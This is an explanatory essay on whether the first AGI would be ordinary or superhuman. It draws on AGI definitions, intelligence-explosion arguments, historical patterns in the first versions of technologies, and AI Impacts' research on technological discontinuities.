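# Would the first deployed AGI be ordinary rather than superhuman? The argument from how technologies arrive and spread

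## What the claim says and what would count as the first AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Several large companies are trying to build one, and some commentators already call GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an AGI. Forecasters mostly argue about when AGI will arrive, but they also disagree about what the first one will be like. Some expect a machine about as able as a person that, like the first steam engines, is erratic, costly to run and slow to catch on. Others expect it to be far more able than any person, either from the start or very soon after.

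In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that new general-purpose technologies "have always started out crummy and expensive", and they expect the same of early AGI. Economists use "general-purpose technology" for a method of producing and inventing, such as electricity or the internet, that is important enough to change the whole economy over a long period. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that the gains from such a technology depend on further investment by the people who use it. Electricity, for example, needed a grid and new factory layouts before it paid off.

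### The argument from crummy beginnings

Ari Allyn-Feuer, then a director of AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, then a research engineer at OpenAI, wrote the essay for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Most of the essay is an estimate of the probability that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable human work for under $25 an hour by 2043. They list ten things that would all have to happen, give each a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and multiply these to get 0.4%. An obvious objection is that an early, imperfect AGI would speed up the remaining research, chip-making and robot-building, so the later steps would follow quickly. They make the remark about crummy beginnings in their reply to this objection.

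On their account, much work remains after a device is invented. Engineers have to improve it, suppliers have to learn to make it in quantity, firms have to reorganise around it, and investors have to trust it enough to pay for all this. Speeding up one stage of production also makes further speedups in that stage less valuable, because the stages that are still slow limit the overall pace.

As evidence, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list technologies that helped to produce more of themselves. Steam engines made coal cheaper to mine, and coal powered steam engines, yet British economic growth per head never exceeded 1% a year in the 1700s. Electricity cut the cost of making generating equipment, but its price and output changed over decades, partly because factory owners first used electric motors as direct replacements for steam drives and only later rearranged their factories. Engineers have long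 used computers to design chips, and the number of transistors per chip shows no jump around the arrival of Verilog, a language for describing circuits to a machine. The list also includes printing, cars and better farm yields. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conclude that in every case the feedback was real but "subcritical", meaning that it aided progress without becoming a runaway process.

They argue that the same will be true of AGI. Early systems will be "extremely expensive and frustratingly unreliable", and companies will need years to learn what to delegate and how closely to supervise it. For example, the business case for videoconferencing was much the same in 2019 as in 2023, but firms didn't act on it until a pandemic forced them to. Even an AGI that is as capable as a clever person and costs as much might change little, because the world already has many millions of clever people and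 employs only a tiny fraction of them in AI or semiconductor research. They think the limit on that research is willingness to spend.

The historical examples are much better evidence for slow spread and weak feedback than for "crummy" first versions. Growth rates and transistor counts measure how quickly a technology's effects spread and feed back on themselves, but they are almost no evidence of how well the first machine worked. Even if the steam engine of 1712 had been flawless, British growth could still have stayed slow for a century. Supporting the word "always" would also require a search for exceptions, and the list contains only half a dozen familiar inventions.

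### The older picture, and where the two part ways

The rival picture goes back to the statistician I. J. Good (1966), who defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, started his own analysis from Good's paragraph and recast the issue as a question of growth rates, in which a system uses its cognitive ability to gain more.

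The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas to many readers with *Superintelligence* (2014). His definition of superintelligence, which the essay *agi (disambiguation)* quotes, covers machines that "greatly exceed the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He treats human-level AI as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. Writers on the subject call the transition from roughly human ability to ability far beyond it "takeoff". If takeoff lasts days or weeks, people outside the laboratory may never encounter the human-level machine, and the first AGI that the world notices is already a superintelligence.

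Good's argument begins with a machine that outdoes every human being, and it gives no reason to think that a merely human-level machine would quickly become one or build one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that a superhuman AGI, or one cheaper than human labour, "could wildly accelerate R&D", but they doubt that the first AGI will be either of those things. Someone could believe both that the first AGI will be crummy, as they expect, and that Good's explosion will follow after a long interval.

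The crummy beginning combines three claims. The capability claim is that the first AGI will be near human level, with gaps. The cost claim is that running it will cost about as much as the human labour it replaces, or more. The diffusion claim is that it will take years or decades to spread through users, firms and countries after it first works.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention "expensive superhuman AGI" and "cheap but uneven AGI" as things that might exist well before AI transforms the economy. The blog post *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?*, a 2023 reply to their essay, illustrates how price matters separately from ability. A human-level AGI at $1,000 an hour would be a laboratory curiosity, but the same machine at $1 an hour would be "profoundly transformative". A superhuman one at $1,000 an hour might be much more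 than a curiosity. Adoption can be slow even when a system is both able and cheap. Many industries still relied on fax machines in 2023, according to the post. Slow adoption of software by firms is therefore not evidence that the first AGI will be mediocre, and the prediction of slow adoption could still be right if the first AGI were brilliant.

### How much the definition settles in advance

A good part of the disagreement about how capable the first AGI would be comes from the word "AGI". The first AGI is ordinary almost by definition if the bar is low enough, but if the bar is high enough it is superhuman by definition, regardless of how earlier technologies arrived and spread.

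*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper largely by Google DeepMind researchers, rates systems by how well they perform on most cognitive tasks. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a superintelligence beats everybody. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of that year were already AGIs because of their breadth. Morris and colleagues place that usage at the "Emerging" level. Under that usage, the first AGI was a chatbot that made frequent mistakes, so the claim that the first AGI would be ordinary holds without any argument about technology.

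Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI is a highly autonomous system that does better than humans at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues match this to their "Exceptional" level, two above "Competent", where they put most traditional definitions. The match is a judgement, since the charter does not specify which humans the system must outperform. But a system that beats nearly all professionals at most paid work, without supervision, would not seem ordinary to anybody. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a more demanding definition in its table of examples, under which AGI performs all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans", so the first AGI could not be merely human-level.

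People often describe AGI as able to do any cognitive task a human can do, which is a much more demanding standard than doing most of them. Suppose a system's scores on a hundred tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, where 1 is the human standard for each task. The system meets the human standard on half of the tasks, so it is about to pass a "most tasks" test. It passes an "any task" test only when its lowest score reaches 1. If all the scores rise together, that takes a tenfold improvement, which brings the typical score to 10 and the best to 100. The first AGI would then be roughly human-level under the "most" definition, but far above human level on most tasks under the "any" definition. This difference shrinks if developers improve the system's weakest skills first, and it disappears if the system is equally good at every task.

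Current systems are much better at some tasks than others. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also mostly from Google DeepMind, defines AGI as median human level on most cognitive tasks. It adds that the first AGI will be superhuman on many of those tasks, because today's models already are.

Whether the first AGI would be ordinary also depends on which humans it is compared with. Morris and colleagues measure a system against adults who have the skill in question, so only people fluent in English count for English writing. A system at the 50th percentile of lawyers, programmers, radiologists and translators would be unremarkable in each job, but it would have a wider range than any living person, since no one is competent at all four. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead uses the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult. That standard is easier to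 meet, so the first AGI could more easily be ordinary.

Definitions of superintelligence also vary. Bostrom's compares machines with humans. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. They grant that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, falling between their two definitions. When such a system first appears, one forecaster could therefore call it a superintelligence, while another could call it an AGI with most of the progress toward superintelligence still to come.

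Some definitions also specify cost and how widely the AI is deployed. Open Philanthropy's contest asked about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to require systems already deployed at scale, and called it "transformative AGI" to distinguish it from lesser kinds. Because a transformative AGI can be neither expensive nor scarce, their prediction of a crummy start must be about an earlier system. They say, for example, that conversational agents "just as intelligent as humans" would not meet the contest's definition if they needed outsized computing resources to run.

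Forecasts of AGI can change greatly with the wording of the question. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study that language models drafted and human researchers revised. They also warn that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, since people who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a scheme of levels like that of Morris and colleagues offers no single threshold, so "the first AGI" has no date until somebody chooses a level.

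Below, AGI means a system that matches people on most or all cognitive tasks, the broad sense used in the opening paragraph, and superintelligence has Bostrom's meaning. Any forecast that depends on a stricter or looser definition has to include that definition.

### First for whom?

The atomic bomb arrived at a definite moment, 5:29 a.m. on 16 July 1945, when the Trinity test showed that it worked. *When We Forecast AGI* contrasts this with AGI, arguing that AGI will have no such definite moment and that a forecast has to specify which point in a long process it refers to.

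AGI could be said to arrive at any of at least four points: when the system passes its developer's tests in the laboratory, when the developer's own staff start to use it regularly, when selected customers buy access, or when anyone can. Deployment begins with regular use by the developer's staff, so a system that has only passed laboratory tests may be the first AGI but not the first deployed AGI. Morris and colleagues would count a system as AGI at the laboratory stage, because requiring deployment brings in legal and social hurdles that have nothing to do with what the system can do.

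The first AGI can count as ordinary at one of these points and not at another. A system fresh from training is probably at its most expensive and least reliable, because nobody has yet worked on cutting its running costs or fixing its failures. If the developer spends a year on that work before a public release, customers get a polished product. If its staff also use the system during that year to build a successor, the public may never see the human-level version. A developer could also sell a restricted version and keep the stronger one, which would make the public's first AGI look more ordinary than the internal one.

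Which point matters depends on the consequence being considered. *When We Forecast AGI* suggests that a few expert-level systems in one laboratory might be enough to design a biological weapon. Good's intelligence explosion would not require any customers. Speeding up AI research might take thousands or millions of virtual workers, and remaking the economy would take many millions, probably with robot bodies.

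### Who expects what

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders hold all three parts of the ordinary view, and the AI Impacts researcher Rick Korzekwa has described similar patterns in the early versions of past technologies. According to *When We Forecast AGI*, getting from a first laboratory system to wide use will take years and probably decades, but it leaves open how good that system will be. *agi (disambiguation)* predicts that some company will declare AGI, people will argue over whether it counts, and the outside world will look "basically the same as the day before". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", and the economist Robin Hanson are known chiefly for expecting slow spread. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe a quick passage to superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic model of the race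 to build AGI, assumes a system that works at superhuman speed and at zero marginal cost. Genewein and colleagues take an intermediate position, describing a first AGI of median human level that is superhuman at many things and may or may not improve quickly. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide the wider debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics". This division differs from the one between an ordinary and a superhuman first AGI, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders hold the ordinary view but put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at about 41%.

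## Why first versions of technologies are usually poor

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that new technologies start out crummy, but nearly all their evidence is about how slowly technologies spread. Rick Korzekwa, a physicist, looked at the first machines themselves in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), an essay he wrote after helping the research group AI Impacts search the history of technology for sudden jumps. He describes four patterns. The first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value. It then improves quickly. Lesser-known advances tend to come before the famous one, and experts disagree about what will work until somebody makes it work.

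The first two patterns lead to different predictions about AGI. If the first AGI is like the first laser, it will work poorly, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect. But they also expect companies to spend years coping with its faults, whereas Korzekwa thinks a poor early AI system is "likely to be followed by very rapid progress".

### Five first versions

The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, laid in 1858, took a whole day to carry a message as long as a couple of tweets. It stopped working for long periods and failed completely after three weeks. Korzekwa traces the failure to its engineers' disagreement about how signals travel along very long cables. The cable was already the fastest way to send a short message, since the record ship crossing of 1848 took almost nine days, but it had little practical value because it kept breaking.

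The first version of a technology can be nearly useless overall and still be a huge advance on one measure. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in a modified bomber. They took the shortest reasonable route, from Newfoundland to Ireland, and crash-landed. No airline could have operated that way. But the bomber flew at 106 knots, which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* counts as about 350 years of progress in crossing speed at the previous rate.

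The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough of the drug to save the first patient, who was treated in 1941. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, insisted that it was only good for surface infections, and Korzekwa attributes the drug's ten-year delay largely to such scepticism and misunderstanding. Mass production in the United States began soon after the first treatment, between 1942 and 1944, according to AI Impacts.

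Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in 1960. It made a spot too dim to photograph for publication, and a physics journal rejected his report. Someone reportedly called the device "a solution in search of a problem", but surgeons were using lasers on eyes within 18 months.

Korzekwa's remaining case, steam on the Atlantic, is the weakest. He says the first ship to cross under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, but he doesn't name it. He may mean the *Savannah*, which crossed in 1819 mostly under sail. In 1838, a good steamship arrived only a day after a stopgap one. The *Sirius*, a small channel steamer, reached New York first that year. Foster (2018), in *180 Years of Transatlantic Steam*, explains that a company had chartered it to beat a rival, the *Great Western*, because the company's own liner was behind schedule. The *Sirius* had to burn several drums of resin to make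 port. The *Great Western*, built for the route, arrived the next day after fifteen and a half days at sea, with 200 tonnes of coal left. IEEE Spectrum's *Crossing the Atlantic*, which gives these details, credits steam with more than halving the crossing time.

### What happened afterwards

Korzekwa reports that the average speed of sailing ships crossing the Atlantic doubled over about 300 years, that steamships then doubled theirs in about 50, and that aircraft doubled theirs twice in under 40. The record times that IEEE Spectrum lists support the steamship figure. Crossings fell from 15.5 days in 1838 to about 3.4 days in 1952, so speed doubled about every 52 years, ignoring differences in route.

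His figures for light are more dramatic. The intensity of the brightest artificial sources doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for more than fifteen years after the laser was invented. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity*, for which Korzekwa collected the data, gives a doubling time of four months for the first fifteen years. Over that period, the total growth implied by the two rates differs by a factor of about 30,000, so neither rate is reliable as a precise number, but progress was extraordinarily fast on both. The laser doesn't account for all of the progress, since the one big jump in the data is the argon flash of 1943, a light source driven by explosives. AI Impacts found no large jump at the laser itself.

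Telecommunications performance (data rate multiplied by distance) doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years after it. This is the least reliable of the comparisons. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) has a warning, added later, that it contains uncorrected errors. The same data also fit a single curve whose growth rate had been rising since 1840, in which case fibre made no special difference. The contrast is starkest for explosives, whose energy per unit of mass rose 20% in the century before 1945 and by 1960 was a thousand times that of the first atomic bomb.

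Korzekwa considers the speed-up a less robust pattern than the poor first version. Computer hardware is his counterexample, since it has improved at a remarkably smooth rate even as its underlying technology changed several times. This exception is especially relevant to AI, which runs on computer hardware.

### Why builders settle for a bad first version

Korzekwa starts by explaining that engineers improve a few properties of a design at a time, often at the expense of others. For example, designers who need a wartime bomber to cross an ocean will give up its capacity to carry bombs in exchange for range. Keeping both would be much harder, and a rival who sought only range would probably get across first.

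Extra requirements also make it harder to learn by trial. An engineer who wants the first model to be powerful, cheap and safe has to work out more of the design by reasoning, before a working device exists to test it. A minimal device allows that test earlier. Maiman seems to have won the race to build the first laser because his competitors' designs, though of clearer practical value, were much harder to get right. Few of the researchers in the race expected his design to work, and when experts are that unsure, a crude device that settles the question is valuable even if nobody can use it.

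The same reasoning explains why improvement can be so quick afterwards. The builders of a minimal device have ignored many easy improvements, which are far easier to see once the device exists. Manufacturing experience also tends to cut unit costs steeply when a new product first goes into production.

The explanation also suggests that a first version should be good when each attempt is very expensive and only a useful result counts. Korzekwa explains his main exception, the atomic bomb, this way, and he allows that a multi-billion-dollar state project could produce a first AI system that was formidable from the start. AI companies now spend on that scale, but they also build and sell a long series of intermediate models, so they get the trial and error that the makers of the bomb mostly had to do without.

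The first buyers of a poor machine are usually people who gain so much from its one strength that they can tolerate its faults. Steamships first took over subsidised mail on the Atlantic, in the 1840s, because people sending letters placed a high value on a fixed speed and a guaranteed arrival date. Most first-class passengers switched to steam in the 1850s, followed by immigrants in the 1860s and freight in the 1870s.

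### Newcomen's engine

The steam engine illustrates all of these points. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, and a jet of cold water then condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, and a rocking beam raised the pump rod on the other side. *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain, 1700–1800* (Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann, 2011) describes the engine as robust, highly reliable and fairly simple. It was very different from the Atlantic cable in those respects, but it had two serious faults. The cold water chilled the cylinder at every stroke, and reheating it wasted fuel. The engine's motion was also too irregular to drive machinery directly.

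Engineers later measured an engine's fuel efficiency by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot on a bushel of coal. The engineer John Smeaton surveyed fifteen engines around Newcastle in 1769. *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* converts his results to an average duty of 5.59 million, ranging from 3.22 million for the worst engine to 7.44 million for the best. The survey came more than half a century after Newcomen, but the *Treatise* judges that the engine had hardly improved since about 1720, so the figures are a fair guide to the early machines.

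Duty can be converted into pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. One horsepower is 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, or 1.98 million an hour. Molesworth's *Pocketbook of Useful Formulæ and Memoranda for Civil and Mechanical Engineers* gives the weight of a bushel of Welsh coal as 94 pounds. The pounds of coal needed to produce one horsepower for an hour are therefore 94 × 1.98, or about 186, divided by the duty in millions. The Newcastle engines needed 33 pounds. A pound of good coal holds roughly 11 million foot-pounds of heat, so they turned about half of one per cent of the heat into work. The table applies the same calculation to later engines. All these figures are approximate because the weight of a bushel varied from place to place.

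| Engines | Duty (millions) | Coal per horsepower-hour | Heat turned into work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen type, Newcastle, 1769 | 5.6 | 33 lb | 0.5% |
| Cornish average, 1798 | 17 | 11 lb | 1.7% |
| Later Cornish average | 60 | 3 lb | 6% |

According to the *Treatise*, a large engine of the older kind burned about £3,000 worth of coal a year, enough to wipe out the profit at many mines. By comparison, the syndicate that controlled the patent until 1733 charged at most £350 a year for a licence. Cornish mine owners and James Watt agreed to judge his new engine against two old ones that would burn 14,080 bushels of coal in 61 days, or nearly ten tons a day.

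This was tolerable at a coal mine, because coal was cheap there. The newsletter Roots of Progress gives two conditions for a Newcomen engine to pay, cheap energy and valuable work, and a flooded coal mine met both. The engine first took hold in the coalfields of the English Midlands. The very first one may have been built at a Cornish tin mine in 1710, but coal was expensive in Cornwall, and Nuvolari and colleagues date the engine's real introduction there to the 1720s. Britain had about a hundred engines by 1733, a great commercial success for the period, although the engine did only one job and made economic sense in only a few places.

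The second of Korzekwa's patterns, quick improvement, fits the engine poorly, since the engine did not improve for about fifty years. Engineers altered the fireplace, tried double boilers and even proposed granite boilers, but the *Treatise* says that they all worked on the boiler and none of them thought of improving the engine. Smeaton did so around 1770, and raised the duty by nearly half just by getting the proportions of the parts right. Such a large gain from so simple a change supports Korzekwa's idea that first versions leave easy improvements undone, but nobody made this one for half a century. Part of the reason may be that the buyers who could tolerate the waste had little to gain from reducing it. Cornish owners, who paid far more for coal, probably looked after their engines more carefully than colliery owners did.

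Watt's main improvement, in the late 1760s, was to condense the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. A 1798 survey described in Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, found an average duty of about 17 million in Cornwall, roughly three times the Newcastle figure. Because an engine needed less coal, it could be profitable further from a coalfield.

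Besides using too much fuel, early steam engines produced only up-and-down motion. Before the 1780s, a factory owner who wanted steam power might use an engine to pump water over a waterwheel, which wasted energy in both machines. In 1780, James Pickard patented a crank and flywheel that turned the engine's motion into rotation. The patent kept Watt from using this design, so he devised a different gear, and then an engine in which steam drove the piston in both directions. That engine ran smoothly enough for cotton spinning.

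Even Watt's engine was too heavy for a locomotive. In the late 1790s Richard Trevithick used steam at high pressure and let it escape into the air, which did away with the condenser, the air pump and the beam. His engine was compact and cheaper to install, but it burned about 25% more coal than Watt's, according to Nuvolari's *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850*. Nearly ninety years into the history of steam, Trevithick had made the same trade-off as in the bomber, giving up some fuel economy to save weight. Cornish engineers later combined high pressure with other changes and saved a great deal of fuel, which raised the average to the 60 million in the last row of the table.

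### Rosenberg on primitive beginnings

Nathan Rosenberg, a Stanford economist, reached a similar view well before Korzekwa. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), he tried to explain why informed people so often misjudge inventions that already work. Western Union declined to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000. Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first saw no point in patenting the laser, because light had never been important in communications. Rosenberg suggests that much of the difficulty is that new technologies arrive "in a very primitive condition" and people judge them in that state.

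One of Rosenberg's examples is the computer. Around 1950 the prevailing opinion was that a few machines could satisfy world demand, and Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market. Rosenberg thinks this judgment, now often quoted as a blunder, was not far wrong about the computers Watson knew. The ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and depended on 18,000 vacuum tubes working at once. Watson and others did not foresee how much smaller, cheaper, faster and more reliable computers would become.

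Rosenberg supports this with survey figures showing that around 80% of research and development spending went on improving existing products. He adds that the steam engine stayed in the mines partly because of its faults and partly because people long thought of it only as a pump. In 1712, nobody could have listed the uses a better engine would have.

His jet engine example supports the pattern less than it seems to. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against little more than one pound for a piston engine. Within a year the British had a turbine running at 0.4 pounds per horsepower. The committee had expected a primitive machine, but a very early turbine was far better than piston engines on weight per horsepower, the measure the committee had chosen. Someone who expects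 first versions to be poor could make the same mistake about AI.

### How far the pattern can be trusted

Korzekwa says that his main purpose is to present the patterns rather than to justify them, and that he has looked for counterexamples but has not done a serious statistical analysis. He puts roughly 50% on at least one of the four patterns being mostly wrong. If the patterns were independent and equally likely to hold, this would mean about 84% confidence in each. His confidence in the pattern of poor first versions is presumably higher, since he describes two of the others as less robust. He also writes that "AI is unlikely to conform to this default" and offers the patterns as a starting point for thinking about how it will differ.

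His sample came mostly from AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps. Members of the public suggested candidates, and the researchers favored those with a clear measure of performance. A technology with no obvious first version, or no obvious measure, was unlikely to be included. Rosenberg's cases, which he calls anecdotal, are also biased because he chose inventions that turned out to matter economically. Inventions that began badly and never got better would not be among them, which makes later improvement look more dependable than it is.

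The first version to reach a famous milestone is also almost bound to be poor. If ability grows in small steps, that version will only just reach the milestone, so the first AGI would only narrowly match people on most tasks. Whether such a version is useful depends on how the milestone compares with what customers need. Alcock and Brown only had to reach the other side alive, which is far less than a paying passenger expects. AGI, however, requires far more ability than AI needs to be worth buying, since customers were paying for AI models long before those models could match people on most tasks. The first AGI could therefore barely qualify as AGI and still be a very useful product.

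When AI Impacts posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that history can support any pattern if one is free to choose the technology, the period and the measure. The commenter noted that the first Atlantic cable immediately cut the delay in transatlantic communication more than ten-million-fold. Korzekwa replied that he was describing what usually happens, not a law. The objection still has some force. "Practical value" is loose enough that the cable can count as a failure or a success, and whether steam fits the pattern depends on which engine counts as the first. Thomas Savery's engine of about 1700 fits well because it could draw water up only 20 feet, but Newcomen's, which came a decade later, sold well.

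In the same thread, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised an objection more relevant to AGI. He suggested that AI might be less like lasers and more like big ships or buildings, which are mostly scaled-up versions of existing things. Korzekwa had deliberately excluded most records for ship size and building height from his class of major advances because they seemed to happen when someone had the money and desire to build bigger, without any real change in method. If AI belongs with them, it falls outside the class of advances his patterns describe.

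Korzekwa agreed that his sample relies on advances with a definite beginning, and that there may be no clear "first version" of an AI that transforms the world. He added that some of his cases, such as penicillin, had turned out not to be sudden jumps. He said the idea about ships and buildings "doesn't seem crazy", and concluded that the height of buildings had tracked the underlying technology very poorly. He guessed that AI would be different, since the capabilities people worry about are worth far more than height, but noted that penicillin was valuable too and sat unused for a decade.

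The answer probably depends on how developers reach AGI. If they get there by enlarging and refining the models they already sell, the first AGI will be closer to a later version of an existing technology than to a first version such as the *Sirius*. It should be about as reliable as the model before it, and its makers will already have found many of the easy improvements. If AGI instead needs a new method, such as a way for a system to keep learning after its training ends, Korzekwa's reasoning applies to that method. Its first version would probably work poorly, even if the rest of the system worked well.

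## How often a technology arrives with a jump

If AI reaches human level in small steps, the first AGI will be only a little better than the model before it. A sudden jump could instead take AI far past human level before anyone had used a merely human-level system. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo tried to learn from the history of technology how common such jumps are. Korzekwa's four patterns grew out of the same work.

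### Turning a jump into years

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of sudden progress, some by offering a bounty and some by searching the web for graphs with abrupt rises. They then looked for measures with usable historical data and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, including the height of buildings and the firing rate of guns.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump a "discontinuity" and measures it in years. AI Impacts extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, to find how long it would have taken to produce the same gain, then subtracted the time that had passed since the last record. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by two a year, and a new device brings it to 800. The extra 200 units are worth 100 years at the old rate, and only five years have passed, so the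 jump is 95 years. A field that makes no progress for a century and then returns to its earlier trend all at once has no jump by this method.

A jump of more than ten years counts as moderate and one of more than a hundred as large. The size of a jump can depend heavily on which curve is fitted to earlier progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years early against an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the warships had grown along something closer to a hyperbola, and on that curve it was only 11 to 13 years early. Many trends were this ambiguous, so Grace also judged whether each jump was a clear break with what came before, and called the clear breaks "robust". Of 88 jumps of ten years or more, only 20 were robust.

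### The ten clearest cases

Ten events caused a large, robust jump on at least one measure. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of them, and the sizes below come from the main study.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
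| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
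| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Some of these jumps happened because a technology crossed a threshold on a different measure. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not compete for the Atlantic record until 1919, when one had the range to cross. The record then reflected sixteen years of gains in speed at once. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the record liner in 1909, so a Flyer with enough range would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The missile made a similar jump because it flies unpowered most of the way and so has to travel at thousands of knots to cross an ocean. Grace thinks anyone watching rockets improve could have predicted that jump.

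The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun had less to do with new abilities than with somebody wanting an extreme machine and accepting that it would be bad at most other things. The ship never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

Jumps were most common in product features like these, which are good to have but aren't the main point of the product. The 16 such trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product served its main purpose, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day, and none had a large jump. This suggests that AGI would arrive in small steps, since AI companies compete mainly on how useful their models are, but six trends is a small sample.

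Of the trends studied, 32% had at least one large, robust jump. This share is a poor guide to technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. Someone who worked on the study explains, in a comment on the LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities*, that the 32% is a share of strong candidates that had already survived a first round of research. The average trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, or a 1% chance per decade. The selection of candidates inflates this rate too, though the average also covers early centuries with data so poor that the researchers could easily have missed jumps.

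Jumps often came with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change of rate, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees per year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees per year after it. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, and an AGI that was ordinary on arrival might not stay ordinary for long.

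Only two of the trends measured AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. The other trend was in error rates at ImageNet, an image-recognition contest. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012 and helped to start the boom in deep learning, was a few years ahead of that trend, but the trend consisted of only two years of results. It's hard to conclude much about AI from these two trends.

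### Why the first atomic bomb worked so well

The atomic bomb is the most worrying precedent for AGI because the jump was enormous and the first version was immediately useful. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as strong as TNT to twice as strong. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, weight for weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and still at more than 3,000 years when the trend is drawn in other ways.

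The atomic bomb was not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives. AI Impacts estimates that building one more bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 including a share of the project's total cost. TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. The comparison is rough, and it favors TNT because it leaves out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb. But it suggests that the first version of a technology can be both powerful and expensive, so a high running cost would not show that the first AGI was weak.

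Grace (2015) notes in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per unit of mass as chemical ones, with a wide gap between the two. She doesn't think this is enough to explain the jump in explosive power, because the first bomb could have used the energy very badly. Jet engines can push a car much faster than piston engines can, yet the first jet cars to beat piston cars did so only narrowly. She also guesses that a feeble nuclear bomb was impossible, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

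A commenter disputed that guess. A bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium would blow itself apart early and yield less than a kiloton, and the United States later built a nuclear weapon with a yield of only ten tons of TNT. If weak bombs were possible, physics alone doesn't explain why nobody built one first.

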